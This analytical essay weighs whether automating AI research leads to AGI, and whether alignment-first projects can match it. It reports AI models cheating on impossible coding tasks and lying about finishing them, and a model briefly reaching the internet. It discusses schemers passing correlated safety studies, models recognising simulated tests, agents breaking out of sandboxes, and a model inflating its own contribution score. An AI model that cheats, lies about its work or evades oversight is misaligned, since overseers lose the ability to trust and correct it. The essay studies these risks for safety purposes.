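Y is the pace of research, L the amount of research labour and K the computing power for experiments, each relative to its starting level. The two halves give labour and experiments equal weight, an assumption for illustration. With σ = 0.7, ρ is −3/7. If K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and the pace approaches (½)^(−7/3), or about 5 times its starting level.

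| Research labour | Pace of research |
|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 1.4 times as fast |
| 10 times | 2.4 |
| 100 times | 3.7 |
| 1,000 times | 4.5 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 |

A company that could run a billion AI researchers would thus do research only about five times as fast as before. That would still be a huge change, but once the pace neared the ceiling, more researchers could no longer compensate for ideas getting harder to find, so progress would stop accelerating.

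The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. With equal weights, it is 2 if σ is 0.5 and 512 if σ is 0.9, and there is no ceiling if σ is 1. An estimate of σ from factories therefore can't settle how high the ceiling is for research.

Of the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress in software efficiency, each growing by a factor of three to four per year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show how well researchers could do with fewer of them.

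*How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, in Inference Magazine, is even more pessimistic. AI researchers run on chips too, so a company with a fixed supply must take some away from its experiments to run them. The article argues that the company should run none unless their ideas are better than those of the best human researchers. It also quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini team who guessed that with ten times as much computing power, the programme might go five times as fast. In the formula above, with σ still at 0.7, that guess would raise the weight of experiments from 0.5 to about 0.8 and lower the ceiling from 5 to about 1.7.

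The best reply is that K does not have to stay fixed. An algorithm that halves the computing power needed to train a model also halves the computing power needed for many experiments. If better software doubled both the number of researchers and the number of experiments, the pace of research would double for any value of σ. This reply works well for small experiments, but less well when researchers need to know how an idea performs in the largest models, because companies tend to use efficiency gains to train better models rather than to spend less on each one.

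Better judgement would also help, because a researcher who can predict which experiments will fail gets more out of the same chips. Inference Magazine agrees that AI systems with better research intuition than people could relieve the bottleneck, but expects automated researchers to have a limited effect until AI reaches that level. AI could also speed up chip production, but Epoch AI thinks companies would have to use it throughout the semiconductor supply chain, which takes much longer than installing a new algorithm.

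### Whether ordinary jobs would come first

Even if experiments were unlimited, research might be too varied a job to automate early. Epoch AI reviewed an official list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six need just abstract reasoning (work with language, logic or mathematics). Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The other four involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing studies. The language model GPT-4.5 also classified many tasks across 12 research occupations as requiring physical presence or complex work on a computer.

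Erdil and Barnett conclude that by the time AI can do a researcher's whole job, it will already have automated a large share of ordinary work. This is a more direct objection to the research path than the shortage of experiments. If they are right, a system that could replace researchers would already be close to AGI because of its commercial training in office work, and automated research would be a result of AGI rather than its cause.

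But medical science is a poor guide to AI research, which doesn't involve handling physical samples such as tissue. AI researchers do need to manage long projects, coordinate with colleagues and use complicated software, skills that are also useful in many office jobs. AI systems could acquire these skills for research first or for everything at once. Because companies train their models heavily on code, automating AI research has a head start over automating work such as estate agency.

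Epoch AI also estimates that research and development accounts for only about 20% of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988, and argues that AI companies should therefore earn more by automating ordinary work than by automating research. That may well be right about revenue, but a company that speeds up its own research also gains an advantage over its rivals, regardless of how much research contributes to the economy as a whole.

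The feedback loop also doesn't require research to be fully automated. METR (2026) made a similar point in its review of Anthropic's February risk report, which it criticised for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. If AI does half of the work and researchers use the time they save to improve AI, the loop has already started, although people limit its speed.

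### What OpenAI has measured

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". The company defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an automated AI researcher, still working under human supervision, by March 2028.

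The announcement includes figures on how the research staff use coding agents, language models that can write and run programs over many steps. By mid-August, the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human labour. Before June, they had worked fewer total hours than the humans. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

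These numbers measure use and are weak evidence of what the company got in return. An agent that spends eight hours on the wrong approach adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI is giving to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers. The number of experiments per person reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown.

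In OpenAI's data, agents succeeded more often from January to July at tasks of several lengths, measured by how long a person would need. Yet in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to intervene at least once. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome. The results therefore apply mainly to tasks with a clear outcome, where agents probably do best.

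High-level planning still accounted for only a tiny share of what the agents wrote. Most of the growth was in code, technical help and monitoring experiments. The agents had taken over a lot of the hands-on work, but people at OpenAI still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic tried to measure the share of the work that AI does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, introduced the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI that resembles the levels used for self-driving cars. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the main levels:

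- AL0: no AI is involved.
- AL3: AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction.
- AL4: AI "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works without any human involvement, from identifying a problem to putting the solution into use.

Claude, the company's model, led 26% of the measured work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

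IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Claude could therefore inflate the index by overrating its own contribution. The headline figure also doesn't show whether the tasks Claude led were the ones that mattered most for the next model.

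Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports a separate study by the company, which suggests that human attention had become scarce. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. But the agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human instructions, decisions or approval. If the reported hours include that waiting, the agents did only about 1.2 hours of active work for each human hour.

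Checking code has become a bottleneck as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review now limits how quickly the company can use what Claude writes. Anthropic calls this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

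1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. If writing code took half of a project's time and AI made it ten times as fast, the project would go only 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed.

The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI had made engineering work 1.6 times as fast, but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. Amdahl's law gives almost the same result if engineering accounts for a third of the work. AI can therefore speed up coding a lot without speeding up research much.

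### How much faster research has become

None of these measures of activity shows how much faster AI systems are improving, which matters most. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

The most direct outside estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which gave the figure of 1.9 for the increase in pace. METR worked with Anthropic from mid-August to late October, interviewed staff, and saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models. It compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, using Anthropic's own index of benchmark results. Diario Popular reports a 95% confidence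 interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for that calculation, and a range of 1.3 to 3 once METR allowed for wider uncertainty. METR concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration.

METR noted that the estimate could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved in general. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. The estimate could prove too low if AI takes over more of the research and speeds it up further.

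Readers also have to trust METR more than usual. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published assessment, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a broader version of this problem, in which evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from what companies choose to release and is too patchy to measure the trend or predict where it will lead.

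The assessment is still much better evidence than staff impressions. In informal polls at Anthropic in October, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. They may have been right about particular tasks, but the company's models were clearly not improving 12 times as fast. METR had already found that the survey in Anthropic's February report provided little evidence, because of its small sample, its framing and people's difficulty judging how much AI speeds them up.

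METR's estimate also gives a rough check on the argument about experiments. If AI use accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, then AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If the Gemini researcher's guess is right, an unlimited number of researchers could speed up progress by only about that much, yet Anthropic's models were still working mainly as assistants. Either METR's estimate is too high or, more likely, the researcher gave too little weight to research labour. A speedup of 1.7 is well below the ceiling of 5 in the example with equal weights, so we can't tell from it whether such a ceiling exists.

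AI can speed up research without creating a feedback loop. If a tool doubles the speed of research and then stops improving, progress continues at twice the old rate but doesn't accelerate further. In the feedback loop Eth and Davidson describe, each new model has to raise the pace again, even without more chips. The rapid rise in Anthropic's index is consistent with this, and METR saw signs that models might soon contribute more on their own. But one estimate for one year isn't enough to tell whether the speed-up is growing or was a one-time gain. The evidence for the fourth premise is therefore good if it means that AI is speeding up AI research, but much weaker if it means that the process can sustain itself.

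### Whether faster research would lead to AGI

Some sceptics doubt that the loop would produce AGI even if it sustained itself, because present systems are best at improving things that already have a score. Thousands of agents could perfect the language model by adjusting training methods, writing new practice problems and making code faster, keeping whatever raised the results. The outcome might be a system that does familiar work extremely quickly but can't form a new concept or learn an unfamiliar job over several months.

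One commenter in *Sparks of RSI?* thinks the main limit on self-improvement is the lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use. In this commenter's view, current models forget too quickly to make much progress in a single run. Even the commenter who considers routine AI research the nearest route to self-improvement thinks AGI is more likely to come from an unknown breakthrough or greater scale.

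Whether the sceptics' argument holds depends on which ability AI systems lack. If it is continual learning, a company could devise a way to score it. The company could give a system a job that lasts for weeks, test whether the system uses in the last week what it learned in the first, and have agents search for designs that score higher. Current methods of automated research might then find a design with the missing ability, even if no agent understood why it worked.

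Automated research would help much less if the missing ability is recognising which new ideas are worth pursuing, because nobody knows how to score that reliably. But people could still supply the ideas. A researcher with an unusual proposal for a different kind of AI might now need a team and several months to test it. If agents did the coding, mathematics and experiments, the same person could test dozens of proposals in that time, so a breakthrough could come sooner even if AI never thought of one itself. It would then be debatable whether to credit the resulting AGI to automated research, since machines would have done most of the work but a person would have had the decisive idea.

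## Projects that start from alignment

The fifth premise of the case for the research path is that alignment-first projects are slower or smaller than their rivals. The people behind such projects usually argue that we need to know how to make an AGI safe before anyone knows how to build one. This is a claim about which order would be safe, so it could be right even if developers learn how to build an AGI first.

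### Why safety might have to come first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, bases his version of the argument on timing. If the first group to build AGI is between three months and two years ahead of the next, it can spend that time making its system safe. If the work takes longer, a less careful group catches up and runs its own system. Alignment work finished before AGI exists doesn't use up any of the lead. Yudkowsky also wishes AI researchers would publish less, because each result that brings AGI closer leaves less time for alignment.

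MIRI planned to supply the theory behind a safe design. For example, it studied how a program could trust a successor more capable than itself, and how a program should estimate the probability that an unproved mathematical statement is true. In 2016 its researchers published logical induction, an algorithm for the second problem. The algorithm treats beliefs as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. It works in principle, but it is far too slow to use and provides no method for training a neural network.

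MIRI argued for a safe design longer than any other organisation but never produced one that a company could build. In 2018 it announced a new, mostly private line of research, and two years later it said this had largely failed. By 2024 it was putting most of its effort into persuading governments and the public to halt the race to superhuman AI.

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, wants researchers to solve the problem of giving AGI good motives before they learn how to build it. He expects AGI to come from something like the learning algorithm of the human cortex and probably not from language models. In his account, the cortex learns about the world, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply drives such as hunger and affection. Researchers who worked out only the learning algorithm could build a very capable system without knowing how to give it good motives. Byrnes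 thinks researchers already know enough about this kind of learning to study motives, and that more detail about the cortex would hardly help.

Many alignment researchers think this is the wrong order, because they need real systems to experiment on. MIRI's experience partly supports them, since its theory had little connection to the neural networks that companies later built. But people can learn to make AI safe through experiments only if the failures along the way are small enough to recover from, and Yudkowsky doubts that they will be. Byrnes also doubts that developers will wait. An AI with no concern for people could still earn its owner a lot of money, at least until it had a chance to act against them.

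### LawZero and an AI without goals

The most prominent attempt to build a safe design is LawZero, a nonprofit that deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in June 2025. It started with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, the Canadian and German governments added C$300 million. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports that the money will pay for more researchers and for computing power in Canada, and that LawZero will open an office in Berlin.

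Bengio objects to reinforcement learning itself. Стандарт's *Кръстникът на изкуствения интелект със спешен призив*, a Bulgarian news report, summarises his view that learning by trial and error encourages systems to pursue their goals regardless of the damage. His alternative, Scientist AI, is supposed to have no goals of its own. It proposes theories that could explain its observations and answers questions with probabilities.

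If many web pages claim that a certain pill cures baldness, an ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI should instead look for the best explanation of why people wrote the claim, which may be that the pill works or that the writers are selling it.

To judge whether an action is dangerous, the system averages over all the theories that fit the data:

P(harm | action) = sum over theories T of P(T | data) × P(harm | action, T).

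Suppose an AI agent is about to install some software. One theory, with 95% probability, implies that this is harmless. Another, with 5% probability, implies a 60% chance of harm. The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.60, or 3%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would allow it.

In July 2026 LawZero published a formal safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes the safety case as supporting an AI that watches, judges and blocks other models. Using an AI this way is not an attempt to build the first AGI, because a guardrail for agents is useful only if someone else has built the agents.

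LawZero's longer-term plans are closer to the research path, as Стандарт reports that its technology should later speed up scientific discovery too. A system that explained data better than any scientist might count as AGI under the definition based on tests of human intelligence, which doesn't require independent action. It would be less likely to meet the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, because much office work consists of carrying out projects from start to finish.

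It is also unclear whether a system this good at prediction would stay free of goals. A user could ask it which action is most likely to make a company profitable, take that action, report the result and ask again. A short program could replace the user, and the two together would act much like an agent. LawZero can refuse to build that program, but to prevent this use it would also have to stop anyone else with a copy of the system from building one.

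### Proofs of safety

The British research agency ARIA took a more mathematical approach in its Safeguarded AI programme, which it launched in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. Under this design, people and AI systems first write a mathematical model M of the part of the world in which an AI will act. They then write a specification of what must not happen there. Before the AI carries out a plan π, it has to supply a proof that

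P_M(π violates the specification) ≤ ε,

where ε is a very small number. A simple program checks the proof, and the AI may act only if the check succeeds.

For an electricity grid, the model might describe power stations, lines and demand, and the specification might require that no line is overloaded. A valid proof then guarantees that the risk is small in the model. If the model leaves out a storm that brings down several lines at once, the proof doesn't cover the storm. This is a more serious version of the mistranslation problem in formal mathematics, because nobody can spot everything missing from a model of the grid by reading it, the way a mathematician can spot a formal statement that doesn't match the intended theorem.

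Safeguarded AI depends on automated mathematics. People could never write all these models and proofs by hand, so the programme needs AI systems that can do most of the formal work, much as AlphaProof needed a language model to translate its problems. Progress in automated research therefore makes Safeguarded AI more practical, but it also means that systems with strong general reasoning may exist before the method meant to make them safe is ready.

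The method suits bounded tasks best. An AGI that gives advice, negotiates and runs companies would need a model of human society and a precise specification of harm. Szegedy's route to AGI has the same difficulty.

### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) has far more money than either of these projects. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, founded it in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts its total funding at $7 billion, roughly thirty times what LawZero received from the two governments. The total includes $5 billion from Nvidia, which also promised access to its new Vera Rubin computing platform, according to Xataka's *Mientras miramos hacia OpenAI y Anthropic, la auténtica revolución de la IA*.

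SSI has one goal and one planned product, so it doesn't need to divide its staff between research and a chatbot business. 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese report, notes that the company had published no research in its first two years. Sutskever has said in interviews that making models bigger will no longer bring the leaps it once did, and that their main weakness is how much worse they generalize than people. If he is right, a small laboratory with a better idea could overtake a large one, which is how the fifth premise would most plausibly fail.

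Nobody outside SSI can tell whether it is an alignment-first project in the strict sense. The company says it develops safety and capability together, which doesn't necessarily mean that it starts from a safe design. According to Xataka, SSI has not made its system's design or training method public. The company might even train its models mostly on mathematics and code.

In August 2026 an investor predicted that SSI would release its first model that month. 凤凰网 also reported an unverified rumour that a laboratory outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning, which some sceptics consider the main gap in current systems. SSI does not seem to have released a model in the next few months. Nvidia's investment shows that a well-informed company thinks SSI could succeed, but the investment is weak evidence about safety, because Nvidia would profit from a capable model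 whether or not it was aligned.

### Companies founded for safety

Anthropic's founders also wanted to make AI safe, but they decided to do it by building some of the most capable models in the world. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, defends this strategy as a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says it means using Anthropic's position to change what its competitors do, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

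For example, Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. Competitors can also copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Amodei admits that this kind of influence works best for the leading company and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

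The critics think the second effect is larger. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic draws others into a race towards superintelligence as well as a race towards better practices, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race while calling for a slower one. In October 2026, Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asking employees who care most about safety to work elsewhere.

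The dispute depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. If other companies would have built equally capable models almost as soon, adding a careful competitor does little harm and may improve everyone's behaviour. If Anthropic's models and demand for chips brought AGI forward by a year, the company would have to make AI much safer to compensate. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but that doesn't show how much faster competitors moved because of Anthropic.

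Access for outside evaluators is a small test of his theory. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI promised the same, as the Race to the Top predicts. Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four respected groups in November, including METR. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models are secretly working against their developers. But OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, and Zvi judges that the access falls short of what an employee has. He thinks Anthropic has not fully kept its promise either. Competition seems to have spread the practice, but in a weaker form than either company announced.

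Anthropic has become one of the strongest companies on the research path. It went public on 19 November. A week later, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the formal proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean to 76,000. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but if the proof holds, a company founded for safety has produced the most impressive result so far from automated mathematics. Its success is not evidence that alignment-first projects can keep up, because Anthropic did not wait for a safe design.

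### How alignment research made models more useful

Alignment research has also directly helped the research path. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for teaching an AI system goals that are hard to write down. People recognise a good backflip when they see one, for example, but would struggle to write a formula that rewards it.

In their method, people watch two short clips of the system's behaviour and choose the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score r such that

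P(a person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If clip A scores one point more than clip B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people made. The system then practises by reinforcement learning, with the predicted score as its reward, so people judge only a tiny fraction of its attempts. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips.

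OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human demonstrations and comparisons, to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The smaller model was much better at doing what the user had asked, though it had no more knowledge than GPT-3. OpenAI used the same kind of training for ChatGPT later that year.

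In a 2023 essay, Christiano concluded that research on reinforcement learning from human feedback had been worthwhile overall. He had seen the method as a simple starting point that researchers needed before they could work on harder problems, such as supervising an AI whose work people cannot judge. He accepted that it had made AI more profitable and so sped up progress somewhat. But he thought the effect was modest, because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful, such as training them to imitate good answers. He also argued that holding the method back would have led people to underestimate what models could do, making progress more sudden once they found out.

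Others, including Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought he had underestimated the harm. ChatGPT attracted enormous investment and pushed competitors to release their own models, so even a short delay might have given alignment researchers more time. Another criticism is that the method rewards whatever looks good to the person judging, so a model may learn to hide its mistakes and seem more aligned than it is.

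The size of the effect remains uncertain because nobody can observe what would have happened without ChatGPT, but its direction matters for the fifth premise. A method that makes an AI do what people want also makes it a better product, and any company can adopt the method once it is public. An alignment-first project that discovered such a method would probably strengthen its larger competitors more than itself, unless it kept the method secret, in which case the discovery wouldn't make the competitors' models safer.

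### Alignment as a condition for training

A company on the research path could come closer to an alignment-first project by pausing training until it had enough evidence of safety. Anthropic once promised something like this, but in February 2026 it adopted a new policy that dropped its pledge to pause. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their training anyway.

OpenAI announced a pause in training in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to a security incident involving Hugging Face and to early evidence that the upcoming model Astra might have critically dangerous hacking abilities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on models intended for release stopped for two weeks and the largest planned run stayed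 on hold for longer. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused significant costs and delays. For example, monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covered.

A second pause followed in September, after a research model briefly gained limited access to the internet. It lasted only 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During that time OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed them before resuming training on 1 October. The pause improved security but was too short to solve any of the deeper problems of alignment.

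On 28 September, shortly before training resumed, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more lasting requirement that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally this would be a full safety case of the kind other dangerous industries use, though OpenAI conceded that it would be hard to make one as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power.

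卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the approval should work:

1. The team responsible for the run writes the safety case, covering how the training shapes the model's behaviour, how the company contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument, and the first team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including the chief scientist and the head of safety. Any one of them can veto the run.
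4. If an urgent alert during training goes unanswered for too long, the run stops automatically.

This still leaves the decision with people whose company benefits from training. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside or outside the company.

By November the conditions were affecting releases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now trains its leading models without live internet access and held back GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time to meet its safety standards. But Zvi's *AI #195* lists GPT-6.2 Astra among the models OpenAI had released by 19 November, so holding back one version did not keep the company from the frontier for long.

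Anthropic has since chosen a longer delay. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on Amodei's essay of 30 November, says the company postponed pretraining its next leading model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Amodei denied that an incident caused the delay. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

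Even this delay is small compared with the recent acceleration. If METR is right that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, losing six full weeks in a year would lower that figure to about 1.7. The real loss is probably smaller, because other research continues while pretraining is paused.

A limit on using new models to build their successors could matter more. Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model this way, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. If a company needs 120 days to build each model and cannot start the next one without the last one's help, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 12% and a 90-day wait by 75%. These figures are upper limits because, in practice, the previous model would keep helping during the wait.

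His proposal would also let the authorities block a model's training or use if its capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Unlike a voluntary pause, such a law would bind competitors too. In September, according to Стандарт, 42 members of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, had called for urgent action in an open letter. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei considers even a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

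Whether a law helped alignment-first projects would depend on how strict it was. A delay of a few weeks wouldn't let LawZero overtake OpenAI, and both companies can meet the conditions they have proposed while training much as they do now. If a law required them to prove that a model was safe before training it, they would need the kind of design that LawZero and Safeguarded AI are trying to develop.

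## Whether alignment research can be automated at the same speed

Alignment-first projects lack researchers, and AI systems could make up for the shortage. If AI can do alignment research as well as it does mathematics, a company on the research path could have its models work out how to make their successors safe. The difference between the two paths would then matter much less. That plan would work only if AI speeds up alignment research about as much as capabilities research.

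### The hope that AI will align AI

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then and set a goal of solving the main technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it on a huge scale. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods detected the misalignment.

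The team lasted less than a year. In its best-known experiment, GPT-4 was trained on the imperfect answers of a GPT-2-level model and did much better than that model. The result was encouraging because people may have to supervise systems smarter than themselves. But Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team before anyone could tell whether its plan would work. Leike said that safety had taken second place to products and that his team had struggled to get computing power.

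The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a detailed case for the same idea in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He imagines an AI that safely does all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building it should be no harder than building a safe superintelligence. So if people could build a safe superintelligence unaided, they could also build this AI first and finish sooner with its help. Even if they couldn't, they might still be able to build this AI.

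Carlsmith worries mainly that safety will fall behind if AI accelerates capability research while alignment research depends on a small number of slow human experts. But alignment experiments often need less computing power than capability experiments, so a shortage of chips might hold them back less.

Alignment and capability research already overlap. *What just happened?*, an essay on the past decade of alignment research, argues that alignment researchers advanced capability so much that the distinction has lost most of its meaning. But even if the same people and methods serve both goals, progress toward one may be much easier to measure than progress toward the other.

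### Why alignment is harder to check

Suppose an AI agent has to make a training program run faster. The company can score the result by timing the program. If it used to take ten hours and now takes nine, and the resulting model is just as good, the agent has succeeded. If the agent makes a mistake, the company loses a training run and tries again.

Now suppose the agent has to show that a new model will behave well once it can escape correction, for example by copying itself to computers its owner doesn't control. The only direct test is to give the model a real chance to escape, and a model that fails the test will have escaped. A simulated chance is safe, but a capable model may behave well only because it recognises the simulation.

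In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that this difference could lead to disaster even if the AIs doing the research have no hidden goals. They point out that alignment researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies about a situation nobody has tested. People often judge such questions badly, so an AI trained on human approval would tend to make the mistakes that people miss. Later experiments usually expose mistakes in physics, but a company might release a dangerous model before anyone finds an error in alignment research.

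Even correct studies can mislead when people combine them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues its own goal. It is tested in ten studies, each of which always clears an honest model but also clears a schemer 20% of the time. If their errors are independent and all ten clear the model, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 1 in 90 million. But if there is a 5% chance that the studies all rest on the same false assumption, one that would let any schemer pass, the chance falls only to about 1 in 180. A thousand more studies with the same assumption would hardly lower it. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions, and they could produce those thousand studies quickly.

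Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI mistakes to be harder to spot because they may not resemble human ones. For example, an AI writing a test might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. They also cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples. The testers could recognize a false claim of success because they knew the tasks were impossible, but reviewers of a new alignment method wouldn't know the right answer in advance.

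### A chain of successors

Leo Gao, who worked on the weak-teacher experiment at OpenAI, describes the problem as a chain in which each model builds and aligns the next. He usually expects AGI to need a major breakthrough, but assumes for the sake of argument that it is only a few years away and will resemble present systems. The chain is then safe on two conditions:

- The first model is aligned.
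- Every model can align its successor as well as build it.

Gao thinks the first condition may not be very hard to meet, but he expects the second to fail at some point, because progress in capability is easier to verify than progress in alignment. Someone could test a superintelligence's capability by asking it to earn a trillion dollars. Even if it cheated by hacking a bank, it would have shown enormous ability. Nobody knows of a comparable test that an aligned system would pass and a deceptive one would fail.

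He concedes that measuring capability isn't easy either, because companies optimise for benchmarks, and a model with doctoral-level scores may not do doctoral-level work. The contrast is strongest for extremely capable systems and weaker for the next small improvement.

Gao suggests looking for a property that is stronger than alignment but easier to verify. Any system with this property would be aligned, though an aligned system might lack it. Researchers would also need weaker versions of the property that they could make progress on now. A company could then put extra computing power into alignment and see whether it was helping. Gao mentions formal explanations of how a neural network produces its behaviour, and proofs of safety like those in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. These are good candidates because a program could check much of the work, though not whether the formal statement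 captures what people mean by safe.

### Judging research without a score

Carlsmith thinks some kinds of alignment research are much harder to automate than others. Some of it tries to improve a measurable result, such as how often a model lies in a test. Much of the rest resembles ordinary science, where researchers propose explanations and test them by experiment. He is most worried about conceptual research, such as describing a new danger or deciding whether a safety case is convincing, because people can judge it only by thinking and arguing.

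Experts can judge alignment research by reading its results, and AI systems can help them by breaking the work into smaller questions or debating its flaws. But experts already disagree about which human alignment research is good, and help from AI may not be enough. Carlsmith, for example, doubts that a large team of untrained online workers could evaluate new work in string theory, however many debates they heard.

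Researchers could also judge an AI's alignment research by the process that produced it. We trust a colleague's work partly because we believe the colleague was trying to get it right. If researchers could read an AI's intentions from its internal activity, they could trust some work they can't check. Current tools are far from reliable enough for this, and a capable enough system might be able to disguise its internal states.

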